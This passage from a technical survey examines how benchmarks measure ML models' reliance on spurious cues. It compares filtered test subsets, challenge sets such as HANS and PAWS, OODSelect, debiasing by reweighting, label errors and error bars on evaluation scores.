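Of the 100 examples that Model G got wrong, 40% are mislabeled, compared with 4% of the full test set. Model H scores about 56% on these 100 examples, compared with 90% on the full set and about 94% on the 900 examples that Model G got right. The gap between the two subsets is almost 38 points, even though neither model relies on a cue. If someone corrected the 40 wrong labels, Model H would score about 96% on the same 100 examples.

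A label error rate of 4% is realistic. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average in ten widely used datasets, and about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on the full test sets. But on corrected ImageNet labels, the small image model ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabeled images rose by just 6%. Larger models reproduced more of the systematic labeling errors, which raised their scores on the original labels. Filtering by errors can increase the share of mislabeled examples by much more than 6%, so it can rank the less accurate model higher.

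### Which models a filter puts at a disadvantage

Filtering also changed how the models ranked, and the new ranking depended on the filter model. The changes were largest on MultiNLI and SNLI with strong filters. Models did particularly badly when the filter was built on the same pretrained model as they were. In those cases, all but the weakest dropped several places, and none moved up.

Phang and colleagues interpret the unstable rankings in two possible ways. Filtered subsets may be unreliable for comparing models, or the models may score so close to chance that small random differences decide their order. On the hardest NLI subsets, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%.

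Later evidence supports the explanation based on chance, with one important exception. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied MMLU-Pro, whose makers started from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, and then reviewed the rest. Li compared 75 systems on the original MMLU questions that survived both steps. Of the 2,775 pairs of systems, 261 changed order between all questions and the surviving ones, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets. But among the 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, where guessing gives 25%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, compared with 1 to 8 for random subsets.

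The exception is systems related to the filter models. Half of the eight filter models belonged to the Llama 2 family. When Li added systems built on the filter models, 36 pairs changed order by more than chance could explain, and in every pair the system that fell behind was derived from Llama 2.

A filter model's own answers can never raise its score on the subset. They matter only when the other filter models are so evenly split that one more result decides whether a question stays. The question is then kept if the model fails and removed if it succeeds. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Li found that this effect lowered a model's score by 4.07 points with 8 filter models and by 0.39 points with 96. The effect partly carried over to new answers. When questions were filtered using answers to one prompt format and models were scored on another, the models still lost 1.24 points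 with 8 filter models.

This also complicates the rule that a score far below chance suggests reliance on a cue. People wrote the examples in the NLI dataset ANLI to fool particular models, and in two of its three rounds the target was RoBERTa-Large. Phang and colleagues found that most models scored at chance in these rounds, while a newly trained RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance. Because the examples were chosen for fooling a RoBERTa-Large model, the new model's low score does not show why it gets them wrong.

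### Examples on which better models do worse

An example that is merely hard should get easier as models improve, or remain too hard for all of them. But if a cue raises accuracy on ordinary test data and leads to the wrong answer on a particular example, models that rely on it more will score higher on the ordinary test and do worse on that example. Finding such examples requires comparing many models instead of using a single filter model.

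An average can hide a group of examples on which better models do worse. Here, a model's *ordinary accuracy* is its accuracy on new data from the same source as its training data, and its *shifted accuracy* is its accuracy on data from another source, such as a different hospital. Suppose three models have ordinary accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. On 800 of 1,000 shifted examples they score 60%, 75% and 90%, and on the other 200 they score 50%, 40% and 30%. Their shifted accuracies are then 58%, 68% and 78%, which rise with ordinary accuracy even though the better models do worse on a fifth of the examples.

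Many studies have found that accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on shifted test data rise together across models, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where one rises as the other falls, including on Waterbirds, where the cue is known. They argue that earlier studies missed such cases by comparing models that were too similar, since different architectures trained the same way often learn much the same thing.

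*Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) examined individual images and collected 1,000 on which models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, did worse as their ordinary accuracy improved. A 20% improvement in ordinary accuracy came with a drop of nearly 20% on these images. Spurious cues are one possible cause of this pattern, and another is a second object in the image. For example, one ImageNet photograph labeled "Dalmatian" also shows a football. Only the better models detected the ball, which moved their predictions away from the official label.

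### OODSelect

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, automated the search with a method called OODSelect. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning data that differ from the training data.) They train a large number of models on one source and record which shifted examples each model gets right. For a chosen subset size *S*, they then look for the examples that make the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible:

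minimize corr(a, Zs / S), where every sⱼ is 0 or 1 and they add up to S

Here *a* lists the models' ordinary accuracies. *Z* is a table with a 1 wherever model *i* is right on example *j* and a 0 wherever it is wrong. The value *sⱼ* is 1 if example *j* is in the subset, so *Zs / S* lists the models' accuracies on the subset. (The method first rescales both sets of accuracies to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%.)

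There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so Salaudeen and colleagues let each *sⱼ* take any value between 0 and 1, and add a penalty, λ(S − Σsⱼ)², if the total differs from *S*. They can then improve the selection with gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

With so many examples to choose from, a search like this could find a negative correlation by chance. To guard against that, they select examples using 60% of the models, tune the method on another 20%, and measure the correlation on the remaining 20%. For chest X-rays, the correlation also stayed negative, though weaker, when the selection and test models had different architectures.

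Each subset has two controls of the same size, one of randomly chosen examples and one of the examples that models missed most often. The table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower for five datasets, plus a smaller one for Terra Incognita. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

| Dataset | Examples selected | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected | Correlation, random | Correlation, most missed |
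|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 of 52,823 | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 of 6,122 | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| Terra Incognita, smaller subset | 1,000 of 6,122 | 0.89 | −0.77 | −0.22 | 0.89 | −0.24 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
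| PACS | 250 of 3,929 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

In the X-ray task, models decide whether a scan shows anything abnormal. They were trained on four collections of scans and tested on a fifth. In CivilComments, models decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the test data differ in which demographic groups the comments mention. Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and its test images come from a new location. Camelyon contains tissue images, some with tumors, and PACS contains images of objects in different artistic styles.

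The evidence is strongest for X-rays and CivilComments. On the subset of 30,000 X-rays, which is 42% of the test data, both kinds of correlation reach −0.99. The main correlation reported for Terra Incognita, −0.77, is less reliable because the rank correlation is only −0.22, and a few unusual models may account for much of the difference. Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions, but the rank correlations in the table are positive for PACS and hospital 5.

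*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. Those percentages match the sizes of the largest subsets. But a correlation of −0.46, as for the 55,000 X-rays, means that models that do better on average tend to do worse on the subset, with many exceptions. It doesn't mean that the best model on average is the worst on the subset.

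### Whether a negative correlation reveals a cue

Salaudeen and colleagues attribute these subsets to spurious correlations, and the controls rule out some other explanations. Random subsets have nearly the same correlation as the full data, so the smaller sample is not the cause. Choosing the images least like the training data often gave a positive correlation, so unfamiliar images alone do not explain these subsets either.

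The researchers also argue that the most-missed control rules out general difficulty and uniform label noise, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. For the 1,000 most-missed X-rays, the correlation is exactly 0.00, probably because all the test models get all of them wrong, which leaves no variation to correlate. Such a control provides little information about examples that only the better models miss. For the 7,500 most-missed X-rays, the correlation is −0.44, so selecting by difficulty alone can also produce a clearly negative correlation.

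Wrong labels could also produce the pattern. In a two-class task, a model's answer matches a wrong label exactly when the answer is wrong. Models that are truly right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time would therefore score 30%, 20% and 10% on a subset made up entirely of mislabeled examples, a perfect negative correlation even if no model relied on a spurious cue. If only a share *m* of the subset is mislabeled, a model with true accuracy *t* scores *m* + (1 − 2*m*)*t*, which falls as *t* rises only if more than half the subset is mislabeled.

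By that formula, the large X-ray subset would need more than 27,500 wrong labels, or 38% of the test set. Fewer would be enough if the models did about equally well on the correctly labeled examples. Random labeling errors therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole subset, though they could explain much smaller ones. Differences in what hospitals count as abnormal are harder to rule out, because a model that learns the training hospitals' conventions well will score lower wherever the new hospital's differ.

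Noise in the training labels can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows mathematically how wrong labels can make a model more sensitive to irrelevant features. In its simple experiment with such labels, more training data raised accuracy on ordinary test data but lowered accuracy on shifted data.

Test designers treat the same pattern as a sign of a faulty question. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, flagged questions whose results conflicted with those on the rest of the test. Experts checked 50 flagged questions from each of nine benchmarks and found flaws in up to 84% of them. In one arithmetic problem, the automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Another question used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about actual birds scored higher.

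Some of the irregular questions did involve a cue. Many models preferred the option "All of the above", which was usually correct, so they did unusually well on hard questions that offered it. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) likewise lists both wrong answer keys and spurious cues among the reasons a question may not fit the rest of a test. The statistics alone can't distinguish a wrong answer key from a spurious cue.

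Another result is some evidence that wrong labels are not the main explanation for the OODSelect subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which handle both images and text, without training them on these tasks. Models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be more accurate on the selected images, with correlations of at least 0.62. If most of the labels were wrong, the better models should have done worse here too. But these models may have seen the public datasets during their original training, so the comparison is not conclusive.

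Descriptions of the subsets give only weak hints about cues. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had a condition in the category "Pleural Other", compared with 61% in the full test set. The share of scans with no abnormality was almost the same (39% and 38%), so a general preference for one answer is unlikely to explain the result. For Terra Incognita, a language model generated descriptions such as "frost", "motion blur" and "reflections or glare", but Salaudeen and colleagues found such descriptions inconsistent. Blur can also make any animal hard to recognise without favouring a particular wrong answer, as a cue would.

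Salaudeen and colleagues mention daylight as a possible cue in Terra Incognita. To test this, researchers could check whether certain species appear mostly in daylight in the training images, and whether models mistake other animals photographed in daylight for those species. They could then retrain the models on images in which lighting and species are unrelated. If daylight was the cue, those mistakes should become much rarer on the same test images.

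## The same models measured both ways

A model can score low on either kind of test for reasons other than reliance on spurious correlations. Testing the same models both ways shows whether those other reasons affect the scores enough to change a conclusion.

### Training models to explain their answers

Ross and colleagues studied whether a model relies less on cues if it learns to explain its answers. People had already written explanations for SNLI and CommonsenseQA. In SNLI, for the premise "A couple play in the tide with their young son" and the hypothesis "The family is sitting down for dinner", the explanation is that the family cannot do both at once. Such explanations might teach a model why a label is right, so that it depends less on the wording.

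They fine-tuned six language models, two sizes each of T5, BART and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters. Half of the training runs used only the labels. The other half added a second copy of each example, with the explanation after the label. For SNLI, they used six training set sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and five random seeds. For CommonsenseQA, they used three training set sizes and ten seeds. This produced 720 fine-tuned models.

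Each NLI model was then tested on two challenge sets, HANS and the edited SNLI pairs of Kaushik and colleagues. It was also tested on two filtered subsets, SNLI-hard and the conflict subset that Ross and colleagues had selected with word counts. A further measure was the gap between the model's performance on the matching aligned subset and on this conflict subset.

Explanations tended to help BART and GPT-2 when there were few training examples. With many examples, they made most of the models do worse on the filtered subsets. Explanations lowered T5-Large's HANS score at every amount of training data, which suggests that it relied more on cues, but they narrowed its gap with 5,000 examples or more, which suggests that it relied on them less.

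### How far the measures agree

To see how often this happens, Ross and colleagues calculated how much explanations changed each score for every combination of model and amount of training data, then correlated the changes. The correlation between the two challenge sets, HANS and the edited pairs, was 0.271. Every correlation between a challenge set and a filtered subset was higher, and the lowest was 0.449, for HANS and SNLI-hard.

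This makes sense given what the tests contain. HANS uses template sentences and two labels, and it targets word overlap. The edited pairs use photo captions and three labels, like the rest of SNLI, and mostly test whether a model takes account of a changed premise or hypothesis. Although people wrote the edits by hand, the edited pairs have more in common with a subset of SNLI than with HANS.

However, the exact order of the correlations is uncertain because six models and six amounts of data give only 36 points. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.06 to 0.55 for the correlation of 0.271, and about 0.14 to 0.68 for the correlation of 0.449.

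Some of the agreement must also come from general ability, because a model that gets better at NLI will usually improve on every NLI test. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) describes a way to remove this effect. For each test set, researchers fit a regression that predicts a model's score from its score on ordinary test data. They then correlate the parts of the scores that the regressions fail to predict. The result is a *partial correlation*. For two tests A and B and an ordinary test T, it can also be calculated from the three plain correlations:

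partial r = (r_AB − r_AT × r_BT) / √((1 − r_AT²)(1 − r_BT²))

Ross and colleagues did not calculate this partial correlation, but their results set an upper limit on it. The change on the ordinary SNLI test had an absolute correlation of at least 0.496 with the change on every other measure. If its correlations with HANS and the edited pairs are both positive, as one would expect, the partial correlation between these two challenge sets is at most (0.271 − 0.246) / 0.754, or about 0.03. For HANS and SNLI-hard, the limit is about 0.27. So the results on HANS and the edited pairs had almost nothing in common except whether a model had become better or worse at SNLI in general.

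### When a score cannot move

The results below, for BART-Large after training on 1,000 examples, show another problem with HANS in this experiment. Standard errors are in brackets. For the last column, Ross and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that each example came with another example's explanation.

| Measure | Labels only | Change with explanations | Change with shuffled explanations |
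|---|---|---|---|
| Whole SNLI test | 84.62% | +1.05 (0.21) | −0.59 (0.37) |
| Edited pairs | 71.20% | +1.75 (0.34) | −2.11 (0.45) |
| SNLI-hard | 73.68% | +1.56 (0.40) | −1.81 (0.50) |
| Conflict subset | 73.82% | +2.04 (0.91) | −2.51 (1.60) |
| Gap | 14.70 points | −2.04 (1.93) | +4.15 (2.85) |
| HANS | 50.18% | +0.44 (0.19) | +0.86 (0.52) |

The real explanations improved every measure, although the change in the gap is about the size of its standard error. The shuffled explanations worsened every measure except HANS.

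BART-Large scored 50.18% on HANS, which is chance level. It clearly does better than guessing on NLI in general, since it got almost three quarters of SNLI-hard right with three possible labels. It probably labeled nearly every HANS pair an entailment, which is correct for half of them. If so, it relied almost entirely on overlap.

The average would barely change even if that reliance fell. Half of the HANS pairs are aligned, so with reliance *r* and accuracy *s* as in the first section, the average score is *r*/2 + (1 − *r*)*s*. If the model can only guess when it doesn't follow the cue, *s* is 0.5 and the average is 50% for every value of *r*. The average rises only if the model relies less on overlap and can also find the right answer another way. BART-Large may not have been able to do so after 1,000 training examples.

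The evidence that shuffled explanations improve HANS scores is weak. Ross and colleagues repeated the test on three more models, which all scored between 51% and 53% on HANS without explanations. Shuffled explanations raised the score by 3.02 points for T5-Large and 0.96 for GPT-2 Medium, and lowered it by 0.21 for BART-Base. Only the T5-Large change is more than twice its standard error.

Scores that hardly vary also produce low correlations, which may partly explain why HANS agreed so poorly with the other tests. Low variation doesn't explain every disagreement between benchmarks, though. Bell and colleagues found that Waterbirds and NICO++ rank training methods differently, and they checked whether low variation was the cause. Worst-group accuracy averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, but scores varied about equally across methods on both, with standard deviations of 6.2 and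 5.8 points.

### A task with no challenge set

For CommonsenseQA, Ross and colleagues had only filtered subsets, which makes the results harder to interpret. BART-Large, trained on 1,000 questions without explanations, scored 48.3% on the whole test and 49.0% on the conflict subset, so the conflict questions were no harder for it than the test as a whole. But it scored about 69% on the 82 aligned questions, which left a gap of 19.9 points between the two subsets.

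Ross and colleagues suggest that CommonsenseQA has so few cues that the whole test is already "hard" in this sense. Its cue words are weak, which fits this explanation, but the explanation doesn't account for the high score on the aligned questions. Those questions may simply be easier.

The effects of the explanations also looked different on the gap and the conflict score. Explanations of why the right option is right raised the conflict score by 2.2 points and narrowed the gap by 1.9. Explanations of why the other options are wrong lowered the conflict score by 3.7 points but still narrowed the gap by 1.4. Judged by the gap alone, both kinds of explanation reduced reliance, but the standard errors of these changes were 3.0 and 2.1 points, so neither is distinguishable from zero. Across the six models, the improvements on the conflict subset were also about as large as their standard errors,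 with one exception.

### Removing the conflict examples from training

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, filtered the training data as well as the test data. Other researchers had tried to remove aligned examples from training sets, so that models would have fewer cues to learn. Reif and Schwartz argue that this never removes every cue and makes the remaining ones harder to study. They did the reverse, keeping the aligned examples for training and the conflict examples for testing. To find the conflict examples, they tried three filters, all based on the language model RoBERTa-Base:

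- *Dataset cartography* is an earlier method that follows a model through its training. After each pass over the data, a program records the probability that the model gives to the right label. Examples with the lowest average probability count as conflict examples.
- The *partial-input* filter uses the same averages, but from a model that sees only the hypothesis or, for Quora Question Pairs, only one of the two questions.
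- The *minority-example* filter sorts the examples into ten clusters that the model represents in similar ways. Examples whose label is not the most common one in their cluster count as conflict examples. A test example goes into the cluster of the most similar training example.

Clustering can find a cue that nobody has identified beforehand. For instance, if most pairs of questions with many shared words are paraphrases, these pairs may end up in one cluster, where the few non-paraphrases will stand out. Ordinary clustering mostly grouped examples by label, which left few examples whose label differed from the rest of their cluster. So Reif and Schwartz trained a new model to predict each example's cluster instead of its label, and clustered the examples again using that model's representations.

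Each filter removed about 21% of the MultiNLI training pairs, and RoBERTa-Large was trained on the rest. As a control, it was also trained on a random selection of the same size. The three conflict subsets each contain about 2,050 of the 9,815 validation pairs.

| Test | Trained on all pairs | Trained on a random 79% | Trained without conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole validation set | 90.4% | 90.3% | 88.4% |
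| Cartography subset | 59.9% | 59.5% | 51.7% |
| Partial-input subset | 79.7% | 79.7% | 68.2% |
| Minority-example subset | 71.9% | 71.9% | 50.5% |

With ordinary training, the same model's score varied by 20 points depending on the filter. Removing the conflict pairs from training lowered the score on the minority-example subset the most, by 21.4 points. The cartography subset was the hardest, but its score changed the least, so much of its difficulty may come from something other than a cue, such as wrong labels.

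Each row uses the same test pairs throughout, so their difficulty cannot explain the drops, and the random control rules out the smaller training set as the cause. But removing minority examples also strengthens the cue, since every remaining training pair has the most common label in its cluster. The lower scores therefore show how much RoBERTa-Large relies on such patterns when nothing in training contradicts them. It probably relies on them less after ordinary training.

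### The same model on HANS and PAWS

Reif and Schwartz compared the minority-example subsets with challenge sets for the same tasks. They used HANS for MultiNLI and the Wikipedia part of PAWS for Quora Question Pairs, so the PAWS sentences also differ from Quora questions in subject and style.

| Test | Right answer | Trained on all pairs | Trained without conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI subset | Entailment | 51.4% | 45.1% |
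| | Neutral | 75.5% | 48.9% |
| | Contradiction | 77.8% | 57.6% |
| | All | 71.9% | 50.5% |
| HANS | Entailment | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| | Non-entailment | 56.5% | 2.9% |
| | All | 78.2% | 51.4% |
| Quora subset | Paraphrase | 80.9% | 27.9% |
| | Not a paraphrase | 69.9% | 33.0% |
| | All | 73.5% | 31.3% |
| PAWS | Paraphrase | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| | Not a paraphrase | 17.7% | 4.9% |
| | All | 51.5% | 44.5% |

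The model's average scores on the MultiNLI subset and HANS are similar, but they are not directly comparable. After ordinary training, it scored 71.9% on the subset and 78.2% on HANS. After training without the conflict pairs, it scored 50.5% and 51.4%. Guessing would score 50% on HANS but only about a third on the subset, which has three labels. The 78.2% on HANS also combines near-perfect accuracy on entailments with 56.5% on the rest, and the 51.4% comes from a model that labels almost everything an entailment.

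The entailment rows also measure different things. On HANS, every entailed pair is an aligned example, because the overlap cue gives the right answer. In the subset, the entailed pairs come from clusters where another label is more common, so the cues suggest a different label. RoBERTa-Large got only 51.4% of these pairs right, even after ordinary training. Some of the errors may be due to wrong labels, since a mislabeled pair is likely to be in the minority in its cluster.

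Removing the conflict pairs from training lowered the non-entailment score on HANS from 56.5% to 2.9%, while removing the same number of random pairs lowered it only to 55.7%. This is good evidence that the clusters and HANS share a cue. The filter used no information about HANS or word overlap, yet it removed most of what had kept the model from following the overlap cue. Few MultiNLI training pairs contradict that cue, and the filter may have removed many of them.

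The Quora results agree less well. After ordinary training, RoBERTa-Large was right on 69.9% of the non-paraphrases in the subset but only 17.7% of those in PAWS. Quora users rarely wrote two questions with the same words and different meanings, so a researcher who used only the subset would underestimate how badly the model handles word swaps. After training without the conflict pairs, the model got 95.6% of the paraphrases in PAWS right but only 27.9% of those in the subset, so a researcher who used only PAWS would miss the model's weakness on paraphrases.

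DeBERTa-Large, which belongs to a different model family from the filter, gave similar results. Its score fell from 74.3% to 57.5% on the MultiNLI subset and from 77.6% to 36.8% on the Quora subset.

When Reif and Schwartz then put back 20% of the conflict examples, the model recovered about half of its lost accuracy, but even with 70% restored it did not reach its original level. Two methods meant to reduce reliance on cues helped little without the conflict examples. One gives less weight to training examples that are already easy for a partly trained model, and the other trains only on the third of the examples on which the model's confidence varies most. The better of the two raised the score by 0.9 points on the MultiNLI subset and 1.8 on the Quora subset.

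### Ranking models by other datasets

For question answering, researchers often test a model trained on SQuAD on another question-answering dataset, rather than on a challenge set or a filtered subset. The other dataset comes from a different source, but it is not a challenge set because nobody built it to make a particular cue fail.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked whether ranking models by accuracy on such datasets gives the same order as ranking them by reliance on cues. They trained five models and downloaded five more. They ranked all ten by accuracy on each of five other datasets and on SQuAD's own validation questions. They also ranked them by reliance on five cues, using Mikula and colleagues' score expressed as a percentage of the model's accuracy.

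They compared rankings with *Kendall's τ*. Without ties, this is the number of model pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 if half the pairs are reversed.

| Dataset used to rank the models | Average over five cues | Distance to a question word | Length of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
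| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| SQuAD validation | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 0.29 | −0.47 |

Elsewhere in the same paper, the averages for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA appear as 0.87 and 0.78. Recalculating them from the published ranks gives 0.81 and 0.76, which are probably the correct values. The order of the datasets is the same either way.

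The ten models form 45 pairs. TriviaQA and average reliance put 40 of them in the same order and four in opposite orders, with one tie. NaturalQuestions and average reliance agree on the order of 24 pairs and disagree on 20. Reversing one pair changes τ by about 0.04, so the differences among the top four datasets amount to two or three pairs. The difference between those four and the bottom two is much larger. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that the unusual formats of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, such as markers between sections of text, may affect scores more than the cues do.

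AdversarialQA is the closest of the five to a challenge set. The paper credits it to Jia and Liang, whose Adversarial SQuAD adds misleading sentences to passages, but links to a different dataset, by Bartolo and colleagues, for which people wrote new questions to fool question-answering models. Unlike the examples in HANS, those questions don't target one chosen cue. AdversarialQA ranked the models about as well as NewsQA, an ordinary dataset from another source.

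SQuAD's own validation questions did nearly as well as the best of the other datasets, and better than TriviaQA for the distance cue. General ability probably explains much of this. The ten models range from BERT-Base to DeBERTa-Large, and the larger ones tend to be more accurate on every dataset and less reliant on the distance cue. Štefánik and colleagues did not calculate partial correlations, which could have separated the two effects.

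The rankings agreed less on the best models, which are the ones people most want to choose between. ELECTRA-Large had the lowest average reliance, but it ranked first only on SearchQA, where the ranking of all ten models was poor overall. T5-Large ranked first on NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, and DeBERTa-Large ranked first on TriviaQA and AdversarialQA. Štefánik and colleagues count only three datasets as disagreeing, perhaps because the top two models on TriviaQA were less than a tenth of a point apart.

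Whether T5-Large is a bad choice depends on which cues go into the average. Its average reliance was 4.65%, against 3.61% for ELECTRA-Large, but about four fifths of the difference comes from answer length. Since people also do worse on long answers, this difference is poor evidence of reliance. On the distance cue, which barely affects people, T5-Large had the lowest reliance of all ten models.

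The same problem affects an earlier comparison by Mikula and colleagues. T5-Large had a higher average score than RoBERTa-Large on three other datasets (61.3 against 58.3), but RoBERTa-Large had slightly lower average reliance (2.8 against 3.0). Answer length accounts for nearly all of the difference in reliance here too.

The training data also complicate the ranking. The paper describes all ten models as trained only on SQuAD, but the names of the five downloaded models, including ELECTRA-Large, indicate that they were trained on SQuAD 2.0, a later version that adds questions with no answer in the passage.

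A dataset can also rank models well even if it contains many cues. Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large separately on each dataset and found that its average reliance on SQuAD's cues was 15.28% after training on TriviaQA and 3.17% after training on SQuAD. Yet the ranking of models on TriviaQA was the closest to their ranking by reliance. If TriviaQA's questions reward the same cues, its ranking probably reflects the models' general ability more than any failure of the cues on that dataset.

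### Tasks with planted cues

In all these comparisons, nobody knows all the cues in the data. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, avoided this problem by creating six artificial tasks and planting two cues in each. Three tasks use lists of numbers. The easiest asks whether the first number in one list is greater than the first in the other, and the hardest involves divisibility by 7, 11 or 13. The other three use sentences and test synonyms, logic and common sense.

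In the synonym task, a model decides whether "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the same sentence with "illness" in place of "sickness". One planted cue is the word that replaces "hate" in some examples, which is "like" for entailments and "love" for non-entailments. The other cue is an opening phrase, "What we think" or "What we believe", which is the same in both sentences for entailments and different for non-entailments.

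Ravichander and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a cue by counting how often the model gives the answer that the cue points to. In the test data, each cue is independent of the right answer, so it points to the wrong answer half the time. A model that ignores the cue matches it 50% of the time, and one that always follows it matches it 100% of the time. With two possible answers, a match rate of *m* means that the gap in accuracy between examples where the cue is right and examples where it is wrong is 2*m* − 1. A match rate of 75% therefore corresponds to a gap of 50 percentage points.

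The researchers trained BERT in the ordinary way and with three methods that aim to reduce reliance on the word or number cue. The table shows the results for a form of reweighting that gives less weight to training examples that can be answered correctly using this cue alone. The overlap cue, such as the matching phrase, stands in for a cue that researchers don't know about. In each column, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for reweighting.

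| Task | Answers that match the targeted cue | Answers that match the overlap cue | Accuracy with neither cue present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 98.6% → 50.1% | 53.4% → 59.0% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Sums | 97.8% → 49.9% | 60.6% → 90.4% | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Divisibility | 97.9% → 50.1% | 68.7% → 99.5% | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Synonyms | 90.2% → 48.6% | 75.0% → 99.9% | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Logic | 84.7% → 49.2% | 63.7% → 90.4% | 100% → 99.7% |
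| Common sense | 92.4% → 47.4% | 72.7% → 100% | 50.2% → 51.1% |

Reweighting almost completely removed the model's reliance on the targeted cue, but in every task it increased reliance on the overlap cue. In the sums task, the gap for the targeted cue fell from about 96 points to zero, while the gap for the overlap cue rose from about 21 points to 81. Any test of the targeted cue, whether hand-built or filtered from existing data, would correctly show a large improvement, and a test of the overlap cue would correctly show that the model had become worse.

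Product of experts also increased reliance on the overlap cue in all six tasks. The third method, confidence regularization, increased it in three tasks and slightly reduced it in the other three, although Ravichander and colleagues describe the increase as consistent. DeBERTa-Large behaved much like BERT on the three sentence tasks. The tasks are artificial, and real datasets contain more than two cues, so the size of the shift may differ in real data. Still, the experiment shows how two sound tests can give conflicting results for the same remedy when they target different cues, as HANS and SNLI-hard do.

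Ravichander and colleagues also removed the overlap cue from the data, so that a model without the targeted cue would have to learn the task itself. On the greater-number task, reweighting raised accuracy on examples without cues from 86.7% to 95.5%. On divisibility, accuracy stayed at 50% because BERT could not learn the task.

The divisibility result would look very different on a conflict subset. With ordinary training, 97.9% of BERT's answers matched the cue, so it would get only about 2% of the conflict examples right. After reweighting, it would get about 50% right. Its score would rise by about 48 points, although the model had only gone from following the cue to guessing.

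## How much the scores vary by chance

A rise of 48 points is too large to be due to chance, but many of the differences in earlier sections were only two or three points. Another selection of test examples from the same source would give a somewhat different score. So would another training run on the same data, because it would produce a somewhat different model.

### Which examples are in the test

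Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar questions. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors. About 95% of the time, the score lies within this margin of what the model would get on the whole supply. The table applies the formula to the BART-Large model that Ross and colleagues trained on 1,000 SNLI examples without explanations.

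| SNLI test pairs | Number | Accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | about 3,200 | 73.7% | 1.5 points |
| Conflict subset | 333 | 73.8% | 4.7 points |
| Aligned subset | 76 | 88.5% | 7.2 points |
| Gap between aligned and conflict | – | 14.7 points | 8.6 points |

The two subsets contain different pairs, so their errors are independent and the gap's standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The gap could plausibly be from 6 to 23 points. It is very unlikely to be zero, but two models could easily look the same on this test even if one's true gap is twice the other's. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 76 aligned pairs, so the margin of error would still be 7.2 points even with an unlimited number of conflict pairs.

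Ross and colleagues report much smaller standard errors, 0.85 points for the conflict score and 1.50 for the gap. They calculated these from five training runs, all tested on the same pairs. If the 333 conflict pairs happen to be unusually easy, they are easy for every run, so the spread between runs does not reflect this.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models tested on 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52 right. Both give the same answers every time, so repeating the test would show no variation. But on a new set of 100 questions, A's score would typically move by about 5 points, so B's 2-point lead is very weak evidence that it is the better model.

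### Comparing two models on the same examples

A comparison is more precise if both models answer the same questions. An easy selection of questions raises both scores, and most of that effect cancels out in the difference. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r)

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions. The more the models agree about which questions are hard, the smaller the error.

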